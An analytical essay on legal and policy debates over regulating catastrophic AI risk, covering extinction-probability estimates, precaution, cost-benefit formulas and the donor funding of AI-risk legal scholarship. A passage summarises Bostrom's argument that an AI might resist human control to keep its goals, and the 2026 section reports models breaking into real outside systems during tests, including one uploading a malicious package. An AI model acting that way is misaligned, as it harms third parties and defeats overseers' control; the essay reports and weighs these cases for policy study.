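Calo mainly doubts that AI systems will turn hostile or defeat every safeguard, while Dickinson doubts that legislators can forecast technology well enough for early statutes to help.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, suggested estimating the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that researchers build an AI more capable than people in general, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then destroys humanity. He argued that past events give some guide to each. For example, AI already beats people at chess and Go, and one system that researchers had trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all because that was fastest.

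Moderate disagreements about individual claims become enormous when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose three people estimate the first four claims in the list, each time assuming that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance gets a 41% chance of extinction. Someone who gives each claim 50% gets about 6%, and someone who gives each 10% gets 1 in 10,000.

A single chain can also understate the risk, because a disaster could happen in more than one way. The chance that a terrorist misuses an AI system adds to the chance that a system escapes control on its own. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) mapped the steps by which a self-improving AI might cause a disaster, and presented the map as a guide to reducing the risk even for people who could not estimate the probability of each step.

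The case for many laws depends on only some of the five claims. California's SB 53 covers disasters far smaller than extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still support it. The same is true of Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

### McGinnis on the cost of regulating early

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, doubts nearly every claim in the list, but especially that law can help. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), he argued that regulators would hold back useful research because they could not tell which lines of research threatened humanity, partly because the threats were neither imminent nor probable. He also argued that regulation in one country might give rogue states an advantage, and that a treaty would fail because nobody could verify what laboratories in other countries were doing. He preferred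 subsidies for AI that posed no existential threat, which he thought would also teach people more about the potential dangers.

McGinnis applied the argument to licensing in *AI's Future*, a Law & Liberty essay responding to Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency. The essay does not mention the Legal Priorities Project or its donors. He regarded a licence as a form of the precautionary principle, because a company would have to show its work was safe before starting it. But even ChatGPT's creators had not foreseen what it could do. He also thought an official would be too cautious, since the public blames officials for approving a harmful product but rarely notices a useful one they kept off the market.

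McGinnis also considered the lives that AI might save. He credited it with speeding up Covid vaccine development and expected it to help with climate change and asteroids. If he is right, a law that slows AI to protect people from one danger also leaves them less safe from others. He added that American rules could leave the United States behind in military technology.

Any regulator would also face a drafting problem, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and a vague standard would leave investors guessing which research officials might stop. The permits that Arbel, Tokson and Lin proposed have this problem too.

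McGinnis is less convincing on why an AI would do no harm. He thought the fear that an AI might want to dominate or destroy humanity confused intelligence with a drive for power, which people have because of how they evolved. He also considered that an indifferent AI might destroy humanity by blundering, but he could not see how a superintelligent system could be so ignorant.

An AI could understand the consequences and still pursue a goal that harms people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) explains the usual argument for this, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and acquires more resources. Such a system might resist human control without hating anyone, just as drivers kill insects without meaning to. Bostrom's argument gives a reason for the behaviour that McGinnis found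 inexplicable, though it does not prove that real systems will behave this way.

McGinnis wrote that the present generation owes equal concern to its children and grandchildren, but he thought threats far in the future are harder to regulate. In his view, officials who don't know how a disaster would happen cannot ban the research that leads to it, so they should wait until they know more.

The argument for waiting is stronger against licences than against rules that help officials learn. A duty to report accidents lets research continue and may help regulators identify dangerous kinds of system. Winter and Charlie Bullock discuss this possibility in *Radical Optionality*, an essay announced by LawAI. They accept that some safety measures hold back innovation but argue that other policies avoid this trade-off.

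### "AI as Normal Technology"

The fullest rival account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control, and criticised the "AI safety community" in general. They expected AI's economic and social effects to take decades, even if researchers kept improving the underlying methods quickly, because companies have to build products and customers have to learn to trust them. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for example, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

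Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to become much more capable. But they doubted that it would become a superintelligence, a concept they called "incoherent as usually conceptualized", or that safeguards would fail so badly that people lost control. They thought organisations could control advanced AI by auditing it before use, monitoring it and limiting what it could access. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

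Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could find out. Their example was an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on a collision course or not, and more observations would show which. They thought the risk from an AI with the wrong goals was similar. They contrasted it with nuclear war, where they thought more research would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

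They therefore objected to basing policy on estimates of the chance of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and nobody has a precise model of how it would happen, so forecasters give personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

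The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress in AI, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group pointed out that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying from it. It compared Narayanan and Kapoor's position to that of people in early March 2020 who thought a Covid pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for because the virus had not yet spread far outside China. It argued that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

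The reply is right that uncertainty can't justify ignoring a danger. But Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to prepare, and their dispute with the AI Futures Project is largely about how to do so. They recommended doing research to reduce the uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They warned that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

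They developed this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. They accepted that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also acknowledged that slow adoption doesn't protect against such misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works.

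They thought restricting access to models would give society only a few months, since freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best ones. Controls on nuclear weapons worked partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They preferred measures that apply at later steps toward an attack, such as paying people to find software flaws and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

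This argument is more about which laws would help than about whether AI is dangerous. It is a strong reason to doubt a licensing law that applies in only one country. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix their software, as Kapoor and Narayanan also recognised. They support transparency requirements and audits, as do many legal scholars who work on catastrophic risk.

### From disaster to extinction

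Other AI researchers accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths but doubt that it could kill everyone. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four writers, one of whom was a vice president at Google, argued that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy. Building one would take a long time, and people could intervene at each stage.

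Both sides appeal to the history of other species. Tokson noted that since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Richards and colleagues answered that intelligence was not what mattered. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction that included many species more intelligent than plants. Their example shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but not that greater intelligence is harmless. Neither history is strong evidence about machines that depend on the species they might replace.

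Their argument about dependence also applies to only some routes to extinction. An AI that wanted to survive would need power stations, but a terrorist who used AI to design a virus might not care what happened afterwards. Richards and colleagues thought governments should do everything they could to stop the development of autonomous weapons of mass destruction, whether or not superintelligent AI was involved.

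In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who supports regulating AI, pointed out that the direct hazard from a virus designed with AI would be the virus, and that somebody might eventually design it without AI. Benthall concluded that lawmakers who fear such a virus should strengthen public health and punish anyone who creates one, with or without AI. That would be sensible even if AI made the work easier. But if AI brought the virus forward by ten years, slowing AI down would give public health authorities ten more years to prepare.

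### Sunstein's limited defence of precaution

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has long criticised the precautionary principle but thinks a narrow version can make sense for catastrophes. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he argued that anyone who tried to guard against every risk could do nothing, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. He still thought it reasonable to pay something to avoid a small chance of complete disaster, as people do when they buy insurance.

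In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three reasons for precautions against the worst outcomes. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians tend to delay, as Posner also argued. Sometimes nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability.

Economists call this last situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrated the rule with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is the sensible choice.

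Gardiner took his conditions for using the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst outcome, from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein doubted that AI meets the condition that people care little about what they give up. Eliminating its worst possible outcomes, he wrote, would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

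Sunstein therefore asked how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. A regulator can sometimes answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. His approach supports a cheap safety test much more readily than a ban on training new models. Tokson used the same rule to defend early regulation of AI, including SB 1047, which he considered a small step. SB 1047 might meet Sunstein's standard if it cost little, but Tokson's broader permits would be harder to justify.

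### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, go much further than Sunstein. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They claim only that scientists cannot rule out extinction, not that it is likely.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, countries may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where the damage could be serious or irreversible. Treaties on climate, chemicals and biotechnology contain similar language. Druzin and colleagues infer that the principle now applies generally, including to new technologies. They then combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats to their lives,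 including those from private companies. People now alive hold that right, so the argument does not need longtermism.

The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is the weakest step, and Druzin and colleagues cite some of the evidence against it. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general legal principle. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw "a trend" in that direction. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment.

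Even a binding duty would leave most of the dispute open. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, so states would still have to decide whether a licence, a safety test or a research programme met that standard. Druzin and colleagues also recognise that countries competing to build AI each have a reason not to slow down alone.

### When is a precaution due?

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, which LawAI itself published, Phillips-Robins (2022) called the precautionary principle "theoretically unjustified, practically indeterminate" for extreme risks. He gave the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of seriously harming millions. The maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst case, would require a regulator to reject the drug. The rule also gives no guidance on pandemics, because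 no policy can completely rule out the worst one.

He wanted American agencies to compare costs and benefits instead, even when the probabilities were very uncertain. An official who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to act, and either choice implies a view about how large the risk is.

American negligence law has a formula for this comparison, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the formula, a person must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the resulting loss. If the precaution would remove only part of the risk, only that part is weighed against the burden.

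The table compares two possible laws, using invented figures. The first requires companies to test their models and report accidents, at a total cost of $1 billion. The second requires a licence and delays useful products, at a cost of $1 trillion. In this example, each law removes 1% of whatever risk of extinction exists. The table counts only the eight billion people now alive and values each life at $10 million.

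| Chance of extinction without the law | Expected deaths prevented | Value | Testing law ($1 billion) due? | Licensing law ($1 trillion) due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000,000 | $80 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 800,000 | $8 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $80 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800 | $8 billion | Yes | No |
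| 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | $800 million | No | No |

If future generations are given no weight, the licensing law is justified only when the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 800, and the testing law only when it is above about 1 in 800,000. Somebody who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 should therefore support testing and oppose licensing.

The results also depend on the cost assigned to extinction. Richard Posner put the minimum at $600 trillion, less than a hundredth of the figure used here. With his number, the licensing law would be justified only if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 6, and the testing law only if it were above about 1 in 6,000. A regulator who counted only the 340 million people in the United States would need a chance of at least 1 in 34 to justify licensing.

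The law's effect on the risk matters as much as its cost. If licensing removed 10% of the risk, it would be worth having even if that risk were only 1 in 8,000. If McGinnis is right that regulators cannot identify dangerous research, licensing might remove none of the risk, and then no probability would justify it. His point about AI's benefits also fits into the formula, since at $10 million per life, the law's trillion-dollar burden is equivalent to 100,000 deaths from delayed medical treatments.

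But the probabilities in the table range over a factor of 100,000, far more than the difference between Posner's figure and the one used here. Two people can agree on the formula, the cost of a law and the value of a life, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the chance is 1 in 10 and the other 1 in a million. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Such surveys don't settle which probability is right, because the answers are informed guesses that nobody can check against a record of earlier cases.

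The formula can still be used backwards, to find how likely extinction must be to justify a law. In this example, the testing law is justified if the chance is above 1 in 800,000, and a legislator who can't estimate the chance may still be confident that it is higher than that. Sunstein recommends a similar method, break-even analysis, for cases in which officials know only a range of possible benefits. Price's rule for unlikely disasters has the same structure.

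Counting future generations would make the loss far larger and could justify both laws at much smaller probabilities. Phillips-Robins warned that if extinction is bad enough, a tiny and uncertain chance of preventing it outweighs a programme that will almost certainly save thousands of people from air pollution. He therefore wanted agencies to support any such calculation with a plausible account of how the policy would work.

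### The tests and incidents of 2026

Researchers learned much in 2026 about what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, but no test measured the chance of extinction. The UK AI Security Institute reported the clearest result on capability in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

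This is strong evidence that AI is gaining dangerous capabilities, at least in hacking. It doesn't show that safeguards would fail, because the institute had switched them off and no defenders were trying to stop the models. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept the result and still prefer resilience, since a company can use similar systems to find its own weaknesses.

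Anthropic's disclosures are more directly about misbehaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

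The incidents support the claim that AI systems can act in ways their developers did not intend, and that a simple human mistake can defeat a safeguard. They also weaken McGinnis's argument that a very capable system would not blunder, because the models were skilled enough to break into real systems but still misjudged their situation. They are poor evidence of hostile intent, since the testers had asked the models to attack something and told them it was not real. The damage was also far from catastrophic.

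McGinnis wanted regulators to wait until they knew more about how a threat might arise. Regulators now have actual failures to study, including one in July in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. These failures strengthen the case for rules on how companies isolate and monitor their agents much more than the case for rules against superintelligence, which nobody has built.

The evidence on biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This weakens the claim that AI lets untrained people make biological weapons, and fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

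However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect. And the trial tested beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the laboratory skills the beginners lacked.

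## Who pays for the scholarship, and whom does it answer to?

Lawmakers can't check most forecasts about AI themselves, so they depend on experts, and donors pay many of the experts on catastrophic risk. Critics ask whether the donors influence what these experts study and recommend. They also ask whom the experts serve, since some of the people the experts hope to protect have not been born.

### Inside the Legal Priorities Project

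John Bliss of the University of Denver has studied these lawyers more closely than anyone else. For five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed the Legal Priorities Project, sitting in on 59 online meetings and reading internal documents. Over three years he also attended more than twenty conferences and workshops and interviewed 53 people who worked full-time for eighteen organisations. His university paid for the research.

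Lawyers who work for social change usually start with a cause they already care about. Bliss found that the Project's members instead started by asking which cause to choose, and were in principle willing to consider any. They compared causes by importance (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglect (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much anyone can do about it).

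At first this led them to focus on engineered pandemics. A pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention, and a lawsuit over unsafe laboratory practices might help. The members thought AI was also important and neglected, but saw less for lawyers to do about it. They moved AI up the list when new opportunities for legal and political action appeared. They made these choices in long group discussions, including at a three-day retreat that Bliss attended.

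After choosing a cause, the members worked backwards from their final goal. One internal plan began with a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", which they admitted was far too vague to guide decisions. To reach that goal, they wanted policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. That required relationships with policymakers, so the Project encouraged its affiliates to take jobs in policy. Before acting, the members asked what would happen if they did nothing. They debated at length whether their comments on a United Nations declaration on future generations would change anything, and whether the same hours would do more good elsewhere.

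Bliss was struck by how often the members debated their own premises, including whether existential risk mattered at all. He thought they were far more willing to challenge assumptions than his academic colleagues were. The Project had hired one researcher "with the goal of advancing longtermism", but the researcher thought the job included looking for arguments against longtermism.

### Can anyone represent future people?

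A lawyer normally takes instructions from a client, but future people can't give instructions, correct a lawyer who misunderstands them or dismiss one who serves them badly. Some members therefore doubted that they could "represent" future generations. The word implies a lawyer's duty of loyalty, and they didn't see how that duty could exist toward a client who could never communicate. They also knew that moral values change a great deal over centuries, so future people might reject whatever values today's lawyers wrote into law.

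They usually answered that future people would at least want to survive, have their basic needs met and make their own choices. Preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship would serve all these wishes. This answer is less useful for ordinary policy. If a safety rule delays a new medical treatment by two years, nobody can say whether people born in 2300 would approve.

Bliss proposed calling the members' approach "astronomical value accountability", after the vast number of people who might one day live. The members disliked the name because it implied that the far future should always come first, a view most of them doubted. One member suggested "internal accountability", explaining that lawyers for future people can't hear from those they represent, as lawyers for a living community can, and so have to rely on the integrity of their own reasoning.

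Some members worried that if they answered only to people so distant and abstract, they might in practice answer to nobody and follow their own interests and biases. To guard against this, they compared their spending with the good the same money could do immediately. For example, $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could instead save a child from dying of a preventable illness.

Members disagreed about how much they owed to people alive today. One thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to follow prevailing values, because people tend to overlook unlikely disasters and distant generations. Most thought they should answer to the living as well, since a catastrophe would kill living people and probably hurt the poor most.

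The interests of living clients can also conflict with a lawyer's concern for future people. During Bliss's fieldwork, the Project set up a team to bring lawsuits that might change the law, and hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public-interest lawyer. Someone injured in a laboratory accident might want a quick settlement, while a lawyer concerned with future pandemics might want a long trial to set a precedent. The Project's members expected this problem, and the Project wrote in an internal report that it wanted to avoid the mistreatment some plaintiffs had suffered in civil rights cases.

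The law sometimes lets one person speak for another who can't, as when a court appoints a guardian for a child. But the court supervises the guardian and can replace them. Nobody supervises an organisation that has appointed itself to speak for future people, although a legislature or court can ignore its advice.

### Policymakers and protesters

The Project's members valued openness about uncertainty, stated how confident they were, and distrusted colleagues who sounded too sure. But they spoke differently to policymakers. One interviewee told Bliss that people in government disliked the effective altruism movement's way of discussing evidence, so "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Bliss reported that advocates often played down uncertainty when trying to persuade.

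All lawyers adapt their arguments to their audience, and a busy legislator may have time for only one page. But uncertainty is central to the case for acting on AI catastrophe. A legislator who doesn't hear that estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of thousands can't judge how much a precaution is worth.

The advocates also thought policymakers were biased against taking existential risk seriously. One estimated that 99.5% of policymakers did not believe humans could realistically go extinct in the next hundred years. Others blamed short electoral cycles and constant demands from voters. They may be right, but assuming bias makes disagreement easy to dismiss, because it is hard to tell a legislator who has considered the evidence and thinks the risk is tiny from one who has never thought about it.

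Research on earlier social movements suggests that lawyers achieve more, and are more accountable to the people they serve, when they work alongside a large public movement. Many of Bliss's subjects were wary of creating one. They feared that it would make existential risk a partisan issue and that recruiting the public would require anger, fear and a clear enemy. They also worried that strong emotions might shift the movement's attention to smaller, more immediate disasters, and that group loyalty might discourage members from changing their minds.

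These drawbacks are real, but staying small also makes the advocates answerable to fewer people. Members of a mass organisation can leave, complain or vote out its leaders, whereas a small group of experts funded by donations depends much more on its donors than on the public.

### Race, gender and the Global South

Bliss found that the community over-represented white men and people from rich countries. He cited a 2020 survey of the wider effective altruism movement in which 70.5% of respondents were male and 75.9% were white. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports similar figures from a 2024 survey, 68.8% and 75%. Neither survey covers legal researchers separately. The Project was unusually international, and the dozen or so people at its staff meetings included lawyers from Africa, Australia and Central and South America.

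Bliss suggested that the advocates' privileged backgrounds might make them less aware of present suffering and so more inclined to focus on the future. But he also found them very attentive to global poverty. He thought the community would make better decisions if it included more people who had experienced injustice, some of whom already live in conditions like the permanent dystopias the advocates fear.

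Some diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals on existential risk. Bliss's interviewees said the diplomats thought these proposals drew attention away from their own people's problems, and distrusted ideas from rich countries. The Project responded by supporting programmes in poorer countries. A Kenyan member ran an eleven-week course in Nairobi for about sixty law students. He said that some had at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given their country's poverty, hunger and corruption. In his survey at the end of the course, the students rated people in the far future as the group most deserving of concern.

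He both taught the course and ran the survey, so the students may have told him what he hoped to hear. If they answered sincerely, the survey is evidence that a short course can change what young lawyers consider important, and donors decide which courses exist.

### How far to trust Bliss's account

Bliss became part of the community he was studying. He held a fellowship at the Project, continued to attend its meetings after his formal observation ended, and contributed to its discussions of strategy. He generally agreed that existential risk matters and that the community was taking useful steps. He also showed members a draft of the article for comment. He disclosed most of this in the article, and acknowledged that his good relationship with the members probably influenced some of his interpretations.

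His sympathy makes the unflattering findings more believable, since he had little reason to invent them. His praise for the group's openness to criticism deserves more caution. The members knew a law professor was taking notes, and readers can't check the anonymous interviews or the internal documents.

The organisation has also changed. The Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff in 2022, compared with LawAI's 28 staff at the end of 2025. Bliss did his formal observation before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared, when members still discussed longtermism openly. Winter and O'Keefe still direct much of the work, so the early culture may have lasted, but nobody has published a comparable study of LawAI. Bliss also wrote little about how the Project dealt with its donors.

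### The critical legal case

Critical legal scholars could use their methods to make a strong argument against donor-funded work on catastrophe, but they have published little that does this. No member of the law and political economy school appears to have written a full critique of LawAI or its donors, so the argument has to come from related work.

Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Grewal, Amy Kapczynski and Sabeel Rahman set out the school's general position in 2020. They argued that American legal scholars had come to treat subjects such as contract and property mainly as questions of economic efficiency, and had stopped asking who holds economic power. Their article was not about AI safety, but it suggests that a profession can neglect a question for decades because other questions bring more recognition, even if nobody forbids it.

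A foundation can change what legal academics study even if every author writes exactly what they believe. It can't order a law review to publish an article, but it can pay ten people to write about AI catastrophe and nobody to write about software that rejects rental applicants. Editors then receive more articles on catastrophe, and law schools see a new field with candidates to hire.

After FTX collapsed, Neil Buchanan, a law professor and economist, made a cruder version of the point about effective altruism. He wrote in *The Effective Altruism Fig Leaf Never Truly Covered the Shame Underneath* (2022) that an ambitious young person can always do well by telling "rich people what they want to hear". He attacked the movement and its wealthy supporters but did not discuss legal scholars.

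In 1976, Derrick Bell, a founder of critical race theory, argued that American civil rights lawyers had divided loyalties. They kept demanding racially integrated schools, he wrote, when many of the Black families they represented cared more about the quality of teaching. He attributed this partly to the lawyers also answering to the middle-class supporters who paid for the litigation. Unlike those families, future people cannot object if a lawyer acting for them mistakenly follows donors' preferences.

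The philosopher Alice Crary makes the fullest argument about money, though she writes about effective altruism and longtermism as a whole. She thinks the movement, like large foundations, organises whole areas of public life undemocratically and draws resources away from movements for social change. She argues that it attracts rich donors because it doesn't challenge the economic system that made them rich. AlgorithmWatch, which is outside the universities, similarly thinks longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" partly because they suit Silicon Valley.

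Crary (2026) wrote in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* that philanthropy can launder a reputation, as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists. She added that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong, and gave effective altruism as an example because it relies on the assumptions of conventional economics.

Crary also argues that nobody can understand an injustice by adding up well-being from a detached point of view, because an injustice has a history in which particular people harmed others. A tenant whom a biased program has rejected can name the landlord, describe the harm and organise with other tenants. A person who may live in 2300 can do none of these things, but enters the calculation alongside billions of others. Effective altruists reply that their method could also measure the value of social movements. Crary answers that better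 measurements won't help, because the problem is the detachment itself.

The Project's own method could lead to such displacement without any contempt for the tenant. A cause scores lower if many people already work on it, and thousands of lawyers work on discrimination, so an effective altruist would conclude that one more lawyer achieves more elsewhere. A critical legal scholar could answer that those lawyers may still be losing, and that their number doesn't show whether victims of discrimination are getting what the law owes them.

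This argument is much stronger against the Project's 2021 agenda than against LawAI's current work. Most of the legal case for preventing an AI catastrophe concerns people alive today, and a memo on incident reporting doesn't require anyone to give up a claim for the sake of people in 2300. The argument about jobs and attention applies to both.

### Choosing questions

Donors affect which questions legal scholars study. Open Philanthropy supported the Legal Priorities Project to reduce existential risk, so the Project would have had trouble spending the money on research into tenants' rights. All foundations influence research in this way, including those that fund work on present harms.

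It is harder to tell whether the donors changed the researchers' interests or found people who already shared them. The collapse of FTX provides a partial test. By July 2022, the Legal Priorities Project had received nearly $1.2 million from FTX's Future Fund, more than $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to an EA Forum page. The FTX money equaled about half of the revenue the Project reported for 2020 to 2022.

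The Project then lost its largest donor, FTX, but continued to work on catastrophic risk from AI. That suggests the researchers believed in the subject and weren't simply following FTX. But the remaining donors had similar priorities. A better test would be to offer the researchers the same money for research on discrimination, which nobody seems to have tried.

### Selecting people

Donors may have the most effective influence when they select people, because a donor who chooses the right people does not need to instruct them. LawAI received 4,971 applications for its 2025 summer fellowship alone. In its annual report, LawAI quotes one fellow who was "quite confident" that the programme had changed the course of their career. Two of the former fellows featured in the report now work for LawAI, and others have joined governments, universities, think tanks and AI companies.

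Founders Pledge recommends LawAI to its members partly because lawyers trained there have gone on to "positions of policy influence". Regulators need staff who understand AI, and LawAI may be supplying people whom nobody else would have trained. But a regulator that hires several lawyers from the same programme will probably hear similar views about which dangers are most urgent.

Donors affect law journals less directly. Two of LawAI's articles went to ordinary university law reviews, at Fordham and Wisconsin. Students run most American law reviews and choose the articles, so donors don't control what appears. But donors can pay for the time to write, which a professor with a full teaching load may not have.

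### Dictating conclusions

There is little evidence that donors tell legal researchers what to conclude. LawAI promises its academic fellows the freedom to reach their own conclusions, and people connected with it publicly disagree about liability and about whether Congress should override state AI laws.

Some of the funded work also makes AI look less frightening. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, studied rogue AI agents as a LawAI summer fellow. He built a simple model in which an agent has goals that conflict with human interests, but limited budgets and the threat of government sanctions make it behave normally. He concluded that legal institutions can partly replace technical work on an AI system's goals. LawAI featured him in its annual report. His conclusion is not what a donor seeking only alarming results would want, though it does suit an organisation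 of lawyers.

Researchers may also censor themselves without being told to. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in existential-risk research, described this in 2021, when they published a paper criticising the field's methods. They wanted the field to be more democratic and less dependent on a few theories, and they expected an argument about the evidence. Instead, they wrote, they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

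Cremer and Kemp went through 28 versions of their paper and consulted more than twenty reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the paper, but others tried to stop its publication. According to Cremer and Kemp, some senior scholars said privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other researchers thanked the pair privately but said they would not have dared to write the paper themselves.

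Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified, and they did not report threats from any funder. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied publicly that he was sorry about their experience and wanted to fund more work of this kind. Their account is evidence of fear among researchers, not of retaliation by donors, but fear alone can keep a paper unpublished when a few donors support most of a field.

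Bliss, who was observing the Project at about the same time, found that its members welcomed dissent. This seems to contradict Cremer and Kemp's account, but both could be accurate. Bliss watched a small, friendly group argue among themselves, while Cremer and Kemp were publishing criticism of prominent people under their own names. A researcher might freely question longtermism in a staff meeting but hesitate to attack a donor's favourite theory in print. Neither Cremer nor Kemp wrote as a legal scholar, so their experience shows only that the same could happen in the legal part of the field.

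### Donors' ties to AI companies

Longtermist donors also have financial ties to the companies that legal scholars want to regulate. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who supplies much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, invested in the same round. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022. Several of the Legal Priorities Project's most important early donors were connected to people who owned part of Anthropic.

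In 2026 the harshest criticism of these ties came from people who themselves fear an AI catastrophe. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote in the same magazine, AI Frontiers, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

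The ties are likely to grow. Employees and investors at AI companies have become very rich, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. In Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker expected "historically large increases" in giving to areas such as AI safety. Money from the sale of Anthropic shares could then fund a scholar's research on how to regulate Anthropic.

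A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer rules that the company can easily meet and its rivals can't. A donor who has promised the shares to charity gains nothing personally, but still has more to give away if the price rises. But much of the legal work is hard to explain this way. The punitive damages Weil proposes could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. Yonathan Arbel, a LawAI research affiliate, argues in AI Frontiers, which also published Williams, that the government should have the power to pause AI development. An investor in Anthropic would have good reason to dislike both ideas.

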